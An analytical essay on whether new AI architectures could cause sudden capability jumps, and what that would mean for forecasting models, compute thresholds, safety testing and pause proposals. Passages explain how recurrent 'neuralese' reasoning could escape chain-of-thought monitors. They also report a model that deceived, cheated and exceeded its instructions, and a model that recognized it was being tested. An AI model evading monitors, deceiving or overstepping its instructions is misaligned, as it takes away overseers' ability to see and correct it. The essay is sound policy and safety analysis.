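Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), has an explicit equation for software. If S is the number of effective operations that one real operation is worth, and I is spending on software research, then

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. A positive φ means discoveries get harder as software improves. Another factor slows growth to zero as S approaches a maximum the user chooses.

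Nothing in this equation is random. If spending rose tenfold overnight, S would start to climb faster but wouldn't jump. A user can see what a jump would do by changing S by hand. In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If the FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, a hundredfold gain in effective compute covers half of it, which automates half of the tasks AI couldn't do at the start.

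A hundredfold software gain would apply immediately to every installed chip, so total effective compute would rise a hundredfold on the first day. But in GATE, the largest training run grows gradually. If its effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year, the run would take about three months to reach a hundred times its former size.

The more serious problem, which Epoch AI acknowledges, is that GATE measures all software progress on one scale. A new architecture might make previously impossible tasks possible while saving little compute on the tasks AI already does. Epoch AI considered the relationship between these two kinds of progress too poorly understood to model them separately. An optional extension lets investors be unsure how far automation will go, and *GATE*'s description of it mentions "surprise" breakthroughs. However, no new method appears during the simulation, and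 the investors only learn which of several curves they were on from the beginning.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future month by month. In the story, automated researchers at a fictional company develop "neuralese" recurrence and memory in March 2027. As well as reasoning in written words, a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry much more information. This would be a change of architecture because it would bring back a form of the recurrence that transformers gave up. Forethought also expects AI to need neuralese to learn well on the job without retraining.

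The date a story gives an event doesn't show how likely the event is. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, said they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that he thought specific hypotheses were worth writing down even when any particular one was unlikely. Neuralese is best read as one of these hypotheses.

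Checking the AI 2027 scenario against events has so far revealed little about whether such an invention is necessary, because the period graded comes before the scenario's neuralese breakthrough. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 percent.

The forecasts behind the scenario didn't simulate individual inventions either. For the period after AI masters coding, the team estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened those times to account for AI's help. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated design for another takeoff model, comes closer. It starts with 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own expected effect on algorithmic efficiency. The effects are drawn from a lognormal distribution, so most are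 modest and a few can be very large. Whether a simulation contained a jump would depend on the distribution's width. If it were narrow, the 10,000 experiments would average out to a smooth curve, as Shulman argued many small ideas do.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI 2027 team replaced its forecasts with a single model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to automate all of a leading company's coding, then all of its AI research, and when superintelligence will follow. In the model, research effort depends on how many experiments a company can run and on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting them. As in GATE, effort raises software efficiency smoothly, with diminishing returns.

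Kokotajlo has asked whether forecasters should assign some percentage chance each year that a new paradigm changes the slope of METR's time-horizon trend. The published model doesn't do this. Its parameters, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, vary between simulations but stay constant within each one.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project made its forecasting model more realistic by simulating the leading company's training runs. A software improvement has no effect until someone trains an AI system with it. The update made very fast takeoffs less likely. It would also delay the effect of a new architecture, if the forecasting model included one.

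Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive set of simulations from their model had given a speedup that large by November a probability of under 4 percent.

The forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. After also considering simpler methods, all the forecasters now expect that milestone in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

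This kind of filtering can only select among futures already in the model. If a secret architecture had contributed to Anthropic's speedup, the procedure would have treated the part of the speedup that METR credited to AI as evidence of better automated researchers and projected that improvement forward. A one-off discovery would justify a higher starting point, but not necessarily a faster trend. Lifland and colleagues discuss several reasons their model may have been wrong and call that analysis highly preliminary.

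### What an average hides

Smoothing matters even when the average is right. Suppose researchers find an architecture worth a hundredfold compute-equivalent gain once a decade on average, at random times. The expected number in five years is 0.5, and 100^0.5 is 10. A smooth model would therefore show a tenfold gain over five years, or about 1.6-fold a year. But in this example a tenfold gain never actually happens:

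| Discoveries in five years | Probability | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | None |
| One | 30% | 100-fold |
| Two or more | 9% | 10,000-fold or more |

The probabilities come from the Poisson formula for independent random events, which gives the chance of n discoveries as e^(−0.5) × 0.5^n / n!. The tenfold figure comes from averaging the logarithms of the gains, the usual method for quantities that grow by multiplication.

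Treating breakthroughs as part of a smooth trend may have little effect on a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone. Suppose the milestone requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, and everything except breakthroughs supplies a tenfold increase each year. If the model smooths breakthroughs into the trend, AI reaches the milestone after 3.3 years. If they arrive at random and developers can use them immediately, the average wait is 3.5 years.

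The individual futures are very different, however. In 67 percent of them, no breakthrough comes in time and the wait is four years. In 18 percent, the wait is two years or less. In about one in six, a discovery itself takes AI past the milestone, so a company could go from well below to well above it with one new design.

Running a smooth model thousands of times produces a wide range of dates but no jumps in capability. Software might improve twofold a year in one simulation and tenfold in another, but capability climbs steadily in every one. The range of dates can still be reasonable.

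Modelers understandably smooth out breakthroughs, because nobody knows how often large discoveries occur or how large they are. Adding random breakthroughs at an invented frequency would make a model more detailed but no better supported by evidence. It would still let people see how much their conclusions depend on the assumption.

### Nine years since the transformer

Scott Alexander's estimate of when the next breakthrough will come uses almost no information. In Astral Codex Ten, he applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The transformer is nine years old, so his median estimate for the arrival of the next equally important paradigm is nine years from now. He gives a 25 percent chance that it will come within three years.

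Both numbers follow from one formula. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within t years is

P = t / (T + t)

With T = 9, this gives a 25 percent chance (3/12) of a breakthrough within three years and a 50 percent chance (9/18) within nine. The reasoning is that we don't know where we are in the interval between two breakthroughs, so every position is equally likely. There is a 25 percent chance that we are in the last quarter of the interval. If so, the nine years that have passed make up at least three-quarters of it, and at most three years remain.

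For the next few years, Alexander's rule gives nearly the same chance of a breakthrough as assuming that breakthroughs occur at random, about once a decade on average, which gives a 26 percent chance of at least one within three years. Over 30 years, the chance is 77 percent under Alexander's rule and 95 percent with random arrivals, because under the rule, the expected remaining wait grows as time passes without a breakthrough.

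The result depends heavily on what counts as the last breakthrough, because that date is the rule's only input. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes modern deep learning in 2010 and written chains of reasoning in 2024. Starting from 2010 lowers the three-year chance to 16 percent, and starting from 2024 raises it to 60 percent. Reasoning chains aren't an architecture, so 2017 is a defensible starting point here.

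The formula also does not account for changes in research effort. Alexander expects growth in the number of researchers to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and thinks AI researchers will speed up the search further. He therefore regards his estimate of the waiting time as an upper bound. Counting effort instead of years supports his view. If research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the past nine years contain about 30 years of searching at the 2017 pace, and the next three will contain about 35. The same formula then gives 53 percent.

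But much of that effort went into improving transformers, and the formula assumes that another architecture of this kind is left to find. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that no comparable architecture exists should lower Alexander's 25 percent to about 12 percent. The estimate also doesn't specify the size of the breakthrough. An architecture "as revolutionary as the transformer" could cut compute tenfold or several-hundredfold, depending on which measurement of the transformer one accepts.

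Alexander's main point needs much less precision than this. He is answering people who say AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm, and even a rough 25 percent chance within three years shows that their conclusion doesn't follow.

### When AI does the research

Once AI does most AI research, breakthroughs could come much faster. A discovery that takes human researchers a decade would take AI one year if it worked ten times as fast and nothing else slowed it down. Each discovery could also improve the AI that looks for the next one.

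Forecasters describe the strength of this feedback with r, the returns to software research. Each time cumulative research doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If AI does all the research, and better software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, all the later doublings combined would take less than 15 months, so in practice progress would accelerate until it hit some physical limit. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. The threshold is r = 1, and Epoch AI finds that published estimates fall on both sides of it.

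A single breakthrough leaves r unchanged but could still start a long burst of progress. If a new architecture let a company run a hundred times as many AI researchers, the next doubling would take about a hundredth of the time. With r at 0.75, progress would take about 27 doublings to slow to its earlier pace. This example is close to the most extreme case, because an architecture that needs less compute to train may not need less to run, and AI researchers, like human ones, have to wait for their experiments.

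Published simulations show more moderate speedups. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that if AI research were fully automated and the amount of compute stayed fixed, there would be about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden didn't expect a 30-fold speedup without a major paradigm shift. In the median case of the December 2025 AI Futures Model, research taste alone could not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20 percent longer than the last, but in 38 percent of simulations the doublings got faster.

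A new architecture might make automated researchers worse at first, which Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand transformers because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and programs about them, but a design that an AI invented last week would have no such literature. An AI that needs many examples to learn might fall below human level when working with the new design until the company generated enough practice material or found a better learning method. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

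### How fast software improves without a breakthrough

Estimates of r depend on how fast software has been improving, and the evidence on that is poor. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose study of language-model benchmarks found roughly threefold progress a year, has since reviewed the other estimates. Including their error bars, they range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is the tenfold rate mentioned earlier (with a range of 2 to 50), though he warns that it could easily change.

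Some of the methods can easily produce implausible estimates. One compares models with equal scores to see how much training compute falls over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain a month, or 244 million-fold a year. A more reasonable comparison uses a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU knowledge test. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

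Earlier estimates of r assumed threefold progress. If the true pace was tenfold and researchers did the same amount of work, each unit of work achieved more. Ho expects this correction to raise r several-fold. But r is defined using logarithms, and log 10 is only 2.1 times log 3, so by this simple calculation r would roughly double.

Scale-dependent gains, by contrast, make an explosion driven by software alone less likely, because compute would hardly grow and these gains would largely stop. Forethought considers a case where software would improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which it thinks could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

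Together, these two corrections nearly cancel. An original estimate of 1.0 would rise to 2.1 and then fall to 1.05, so close to the threshold that small errors would decide the outcome. Ho now leans toward thinking an explosion is less likely than he once did. He sees about a 15 percent chance of one that brings five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

A new architecture found during such an explosion would be a partial exception. If its advantage reached a hundredfold at 10^24 FLOP, a company that already had that much compute could get the whole gain at once, but the gain would then stop growing until the company obtained more chips. Ho doubts that many such designs are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but he can't rule out that a large population of AI researchers would do better. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software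 intelligence explosion* adds that algorithmic improvements also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so a shortage of compute would matter less over time.

### Whether forecasters expect to need a breakthrough

Many forecasters think current methods can automate AI research, which will then lead to new paradigms. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was very unimpressed by most arguments about the limits of today's approach. He took two limits seriously: current systems can't keep learning after training, and they need huge amounts of data. But he thought much larger versions might automate nearly all AI research anyway, for example by learning from all of a company's deployed agents at once. He expected the missing breakthroughs to come soon after that. Forethought similarly expects automated researchers to invent techniques as important as the transformer, including a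 way of learning from far less data.

Recent forecasting errors are consistent with this view. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that time horizons were growing perhaps 50 percent faster than their historical rate, without any very large jumps. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, up from about five hours. By early March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached an estimated 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that her forecasts were much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so even a real several-fold jump would have been hard to tell from noise.

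The people who run AI laboratories disagree more sharply. According to AI Futures Project, at the end of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving dates for AGI as early as 2027 and 2028. Altman expects both AGI and a major new architecture but doesn't claim that either depends on the other. Sutskever and LeCun think something essential is missing. LeCun expects the first AGI to use deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

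If Kokotajlo is right, the smooth models could be accurate until AI takes over AI research and then miss a rapid series of new architectures. If LeCun is right, they will predict AGI too early, because they extrapolate progress in a method that can't reach AGI, and when AGI arrives will depend on a discovery that none of them simulates.

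## What the possibility means for safety preparation

Many safety rules, like most forecasts, are based on the assumption that AI improves smoothly. A new architecture could mean that training compute no longer roughly indicates ability, so regulators could not rely on it to decide which models need scrutiny. At the same time, it could make a developer's experience with its last model a poor guide to the next one.

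### Legal thresholds for compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other extra duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Suppose a developer finds a design with a 30-fold compute-equivalent gain, about what Gundlach and colleagues measured between the LSTM and the transformer at the lower of two loss levels. To match an ordinary model at the EU threshold, the developer would need only 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of theoretical speed could do that in ten days. The developer could also stay just under the EU threshold and train a model that matches an ordinary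 one trained with almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, but somebody has to notice those abilities first.

Legislators could lower the thresholds. Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for an American threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would make up for a tenfold gain but not a 30-fold one. With the new design, matching an ordinary 10^26 FLOP model would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under that threshold. To make up for the whole gain, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That would also cover ordinary models only a little larger than 2020's GPT-3, most of which pose little risk.

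Compute thresholds already miss some leading models, since Anthropic used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run.

In an online discussion, backslashN worried that Anthropic's low compute use undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, inspectors would also have to find clusters a thirtieth of that size. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, and that the strongest ones may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

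If the gain from a new architecture grows with scale, small developers, including any trying to avoid regulation, would benefit less than companies that already have enormous clusters. With the LSTM and transformer exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a design that gives a 30-fold gain over an ordinary 10^26 FLOP model would give only about a 16-fold gain over a 10^25 FLOP one.

### Deciding when to test

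Developers have also used effective compute to schedule safety tests. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months regardless. OpenAI's 2023 framework required them after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Its 2025 revision also covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

These rules work only if the developer knows how large the gain is. If a company trains a new design with the same 10^26 FLOP as its last model, a count of operations shows no increase. But if the design is 30 times as efficient, effective compute has grown by more than two fourfold steps, and the company has missed at least two rounds of testing.

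Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company that relied on the measurement at 10^20 FLOP would expect a 10 percent gain and skip a test that the fourfold rule required. Davidson guesses that companies remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months, which should keep such errors small for methods already in use, but a new design would have no history of repeated measurement.

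Testing on fixed dates doesn't require measuring efficiency, but capability can rise a lot between tests even without a new architecture. Anthropic's best internal model scored 175.8 on the company's capability index in August 2026 and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. A rule that required testing only before public release would have missed the November model, which Anthropic was already using internally.

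### Limits based on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. A loss limit would work better than a compute threshold for the 30-fold design, because the developer would reach the limit with a thirtieth of the usual compute. It would also give developers an early warning, since they can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

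Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which let o3 outscore GPT-4.5 despite a worse pretraining loss.

Developers could also make the loss look worse and give up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for low loss. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this, including changing the training objective or switching to text diffusion. A developer might adopt text diffusion for good reasons, and the model's loss would not be directly comparable with a standard language model's. A brain-like system of the kind Steven Byrnes expects might predict text badly and still be highly capable.

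Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and scored their misaligned behavior. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

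In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure. They note that someone could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, even though its loss on ordinary text would be terrible. They still think a loss limit would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow progress.

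### What carries over from weaker models

Much safety work depends on models resembling their predecessors. Researchers find a problem in one model, develop a fix and apply it to the next. Some also hope to use each generation to help make the next one safe. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. The old model has a reasonable chance of spotting the new one's mistakes if the new one is only slightly stronger, but a smaller chance after a large jump.

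A change in how systems learn could make them harder to align even without a large jump in capability. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, quoted in the essay, says language models are easier to align than the game-playing agents that once looked like the path to AGI, because language models learn a great deal about human values from text. Agents trained from scratch to win games would know little about those values. Byrnes's brain-like system would also learn mostly from its own experience, so some of that advantage could disappear.

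A transformer variant with a better feed-forward layer would be much less concerning, since it would still learn from the same text and go through the same later training. How much safety knowledge carries over probably depends more on how a system learns than on how much compute it saves.

### Monitoring that depends on written reasoning

A person or another AI model can read the steps a reasoning model writes out and intervene if, for example, an agent plans to get around a permission check. This works because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so when a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down a partial result and continue from there.

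A model with a recurrent design, like the neuralese in *AI 2027*, could reason without writing anything down. A monitor would see only numbers, with no reliable way to translate them into words. Developers would still have a strong performance reason to adopt such a design, because it could pass on far more information at each step. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits, almost 5,000 times as much.

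In 2025, researchers from several leading developers and safety organizations jointly called models' written reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity for oversight. They warned that this opportunity could disappear if models reasoned in internal states instead of in writing, and urged developers to consider this risk when choosing an architecture.

Written reasoning is becoming less reliable even without such a change. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to.

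Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve at the same pace. That is a reasonable answer while models reason in text that a monitor can read. If the reasoning moved into internal states, a stronger monitor would first have to learn what those states meant, and nobody could give it correct translations to learn from.

Most of the architectural changes adopted so far don't have this problem, because mixture-of-experts models and attention hybrids still reason in text. The loss of oversight could also be partial. For example, the Mobius model from Shanghai gives much shorter answers than the model it was converted from, so a monitor would have less to read.

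Developers can monitor an agent's actions whatever its architecture, because it still has to run commands, open files and send messages. But actions reveal a plan later than written reasoning does, sometimes too late to stop it.

### Current practice

Developers now mostly judge each new model on its own test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company judged that the model's ability to speed up its AI research was "in line with current trends".

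These tests measure ability directly, so in principle they could reveal a jump from any architecture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubts they would do so in time. In the biology tests for Mythos 5.2, teams of experts wrote reports with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

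Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biology. But he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a step change, and he is not convinced that these tests would catch it in advance. He also wanted Anthropic to say what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. Without a number fixed beforehand, a company can treat even a large increase as one more improvement.

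OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that tests can stop a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

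There is no public evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had a new architecture. The case shows that behavior can get worse within weeks between two versions in the same series, so good results from one model are weak evidence about the next, even without a new architecture. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

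Competition makes it harder for a company to delay. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic revised its safety policy, Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training alone while its competitors continued. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but restricts it much less than the old one did. A company with a 15-month lead from a secret architecture could delay more easily, if it knew how far ahead it was.

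### The proposed waiting period

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

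The expected delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

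But that model has no architectural breakthroughs in it, and a wait would matter more after one. If research speed depends only on the best model available, the delay from a single wait is

delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as people alone and the new one makes it 1.9 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays research by about 6 days. If a new architecture makes research 5 times as fast, the same wait delays it by about 40 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when progress is smooth and the most delay after a jump, when testers most need the time.

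Sixty days might still be too short to understand an unfamiliar design. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if recursive self-improvement took six more generations of Claude, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

### Whether continuous progress is safer

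*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for gradual progress, which gives legislators time to write rules and people time to adapt. It also lets safety researchers experiment on systems that are powerful but not yet extremely dangerous. A jump could take capability past what existing safeguards can handle before anyone can strengthen them.

The argument is persuasive if people use the extra time well, but gradual progress can make them complacent. Each new model that causes no disaster makes warnings sound more alarmist, and companies come to depend on AI too much to give it up. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. A developer is less likely to analyze the twentieth small upgrade as carefully. If each of 20 upgrades carried an independent 1 percent chance of disaster, the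 total risk would be about 18 percent.

Gradual progress still seems safer on balance, because people can learn from small failures and stop between steps, but they may not be able to choose it. One reader of the essay objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. If a very powerful learning algorithm exists and needs little compute, a company can't make takeoff gradual by releasing chatbots sooner.

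### Pauses and overhang

Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that reaching AGI soon might be safer than reaching it later, partly because less spare compute would have built up. On this view, a moratorium on large training runs could be dangerous because the chips and methods accumulated during it would all be available as soon as it ended.

The size of that overhang depends on what stops. Suppose that the available computing power doubles every year and better methods triple its effectiveness. After two years without larger training runs, developers could immediately increase effective compute by these factors:

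| What stops for two years | Increase available at the end |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs only | 36-fold |
| Larger runs and growth in computing power | 9-fold |
| Larger runs and research on methods | 4-fold |
| All three | None |

Without a pause, effective compute would also have grown 36-fold, but over two years instead of in one step. Governments could avoid the step by raising the permitted size of training runs gradually after the pause, if they could still enforce the limit. They could also restrict chips, which one of the essay's readers thought would be easier than controlling software because chip production depends on a fragile supply chain that a few countries could slow down.

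Another reader estimated that a pause might gain six months now but lose three months later, when progress resumed faster. The pause would be worthwhile for safety work if later time were worth less than twice as much as time now. The reader who considered chips easier to control also thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, in which case the pause would lose more than it gained.

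The essay's case for hurrying also depended on the assumption that coordination was easiest while there were few leading labs, all of them Western. Both of the essay's main reasons for moving quickly look weaker in late 2026, because Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier and the companies have already built up enormous computing power.

Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that developers can make it safe. Lifland wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough.

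### Whether compute limits slow discovery

A limit on large training runs would not necessarily slow the search for better architectures, and might speed it up, because researchers who weren't allowed to train a bigger model could spend their time looking for a more efficient one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic raises this problem with limits on pretraining, and that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Peter Barnett's survey found that researchers had developed about half of 36 important innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A limit aimed at runs of 10^26 FLOP would not affect experiments of that size.

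Lifland favors caps on all the compute a company uses for AI research. These would restrict experiments as well as final training runs, and limit how many AI agents could work on new designs. Barnett's figures suggest that such caps would slow discovery more over time, since the compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The caps would be especially effective against designs whose advantage appears only at large scale, because researchers could not run the experiments that reveal it.

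Even a strict cap on compute would do little to stop someone from developing a brain-like system on ten chips, the scenario Byrnes fears most. Compute limits are therefore most useful against the architectures that need the most compute.

### Measures worth taking under either view

Regulators could require further tests for any model that reaches a set score on a few quick, inexpensive evaluations, even if its training took little compute. This would help whether progress is smooth or sudden. The requirement would need to cover internal models, which evaluators working inside the companies could examine. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and 机器之心 reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting them.

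It would also be useful for companies to report large efficiency gains confidentially. Davidson asks companies to publish data on algorithmic progress so that outsiders can judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Regulators could use the same data to adjust compute thresholds. A useful report would give the gain at two or more scales, because a single figure can't show whether the gain grows with compute. Companies would want strong protection for these reports, since even knowing that an unusual design works could help a rival.

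A developer can also scale a new design in stages. Suppose it has 10^26 FLOP available and expects the design to use compute 30 times as efficiently as an existing model trained with the same amount. It could first train a version with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which should perform about as well as the existing model. Any difference in behavior would be more likely to come from the design than from greater ability. A second version could use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly halfway between the first version and the full model on a logarithmic scale. The two trial versions together would use about 22 percent as much compute as the final run.

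Scaling a new architecture in stages gives researchers weaker versions to study, which they would not have if capability jumped suddenly. It also makes commercial sense, because developers already test new designs at increasing sizes before they commit to a large run. They would mainly need to add safety tests at each stage and agree beforehand on which results would stop them from moving to the next stage.

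Other preparations make sense mainly for people who think a jump is fairly likely. A threshold of 3 × 10^23 FLOP would burden many developers of ordinary models to guard against one exceptional design. Keeping large safety margins for a sudden hundredfold gain could delay useful systems for years. Building monitoring tools for architectures that nobody uses yet could also be wasted work, but a small research group could do it at far less cost than either of the other two preparations. Funding such a group seems reasonable even if the chance of a transformer-sized breakthrough within three years is only 12 percent.
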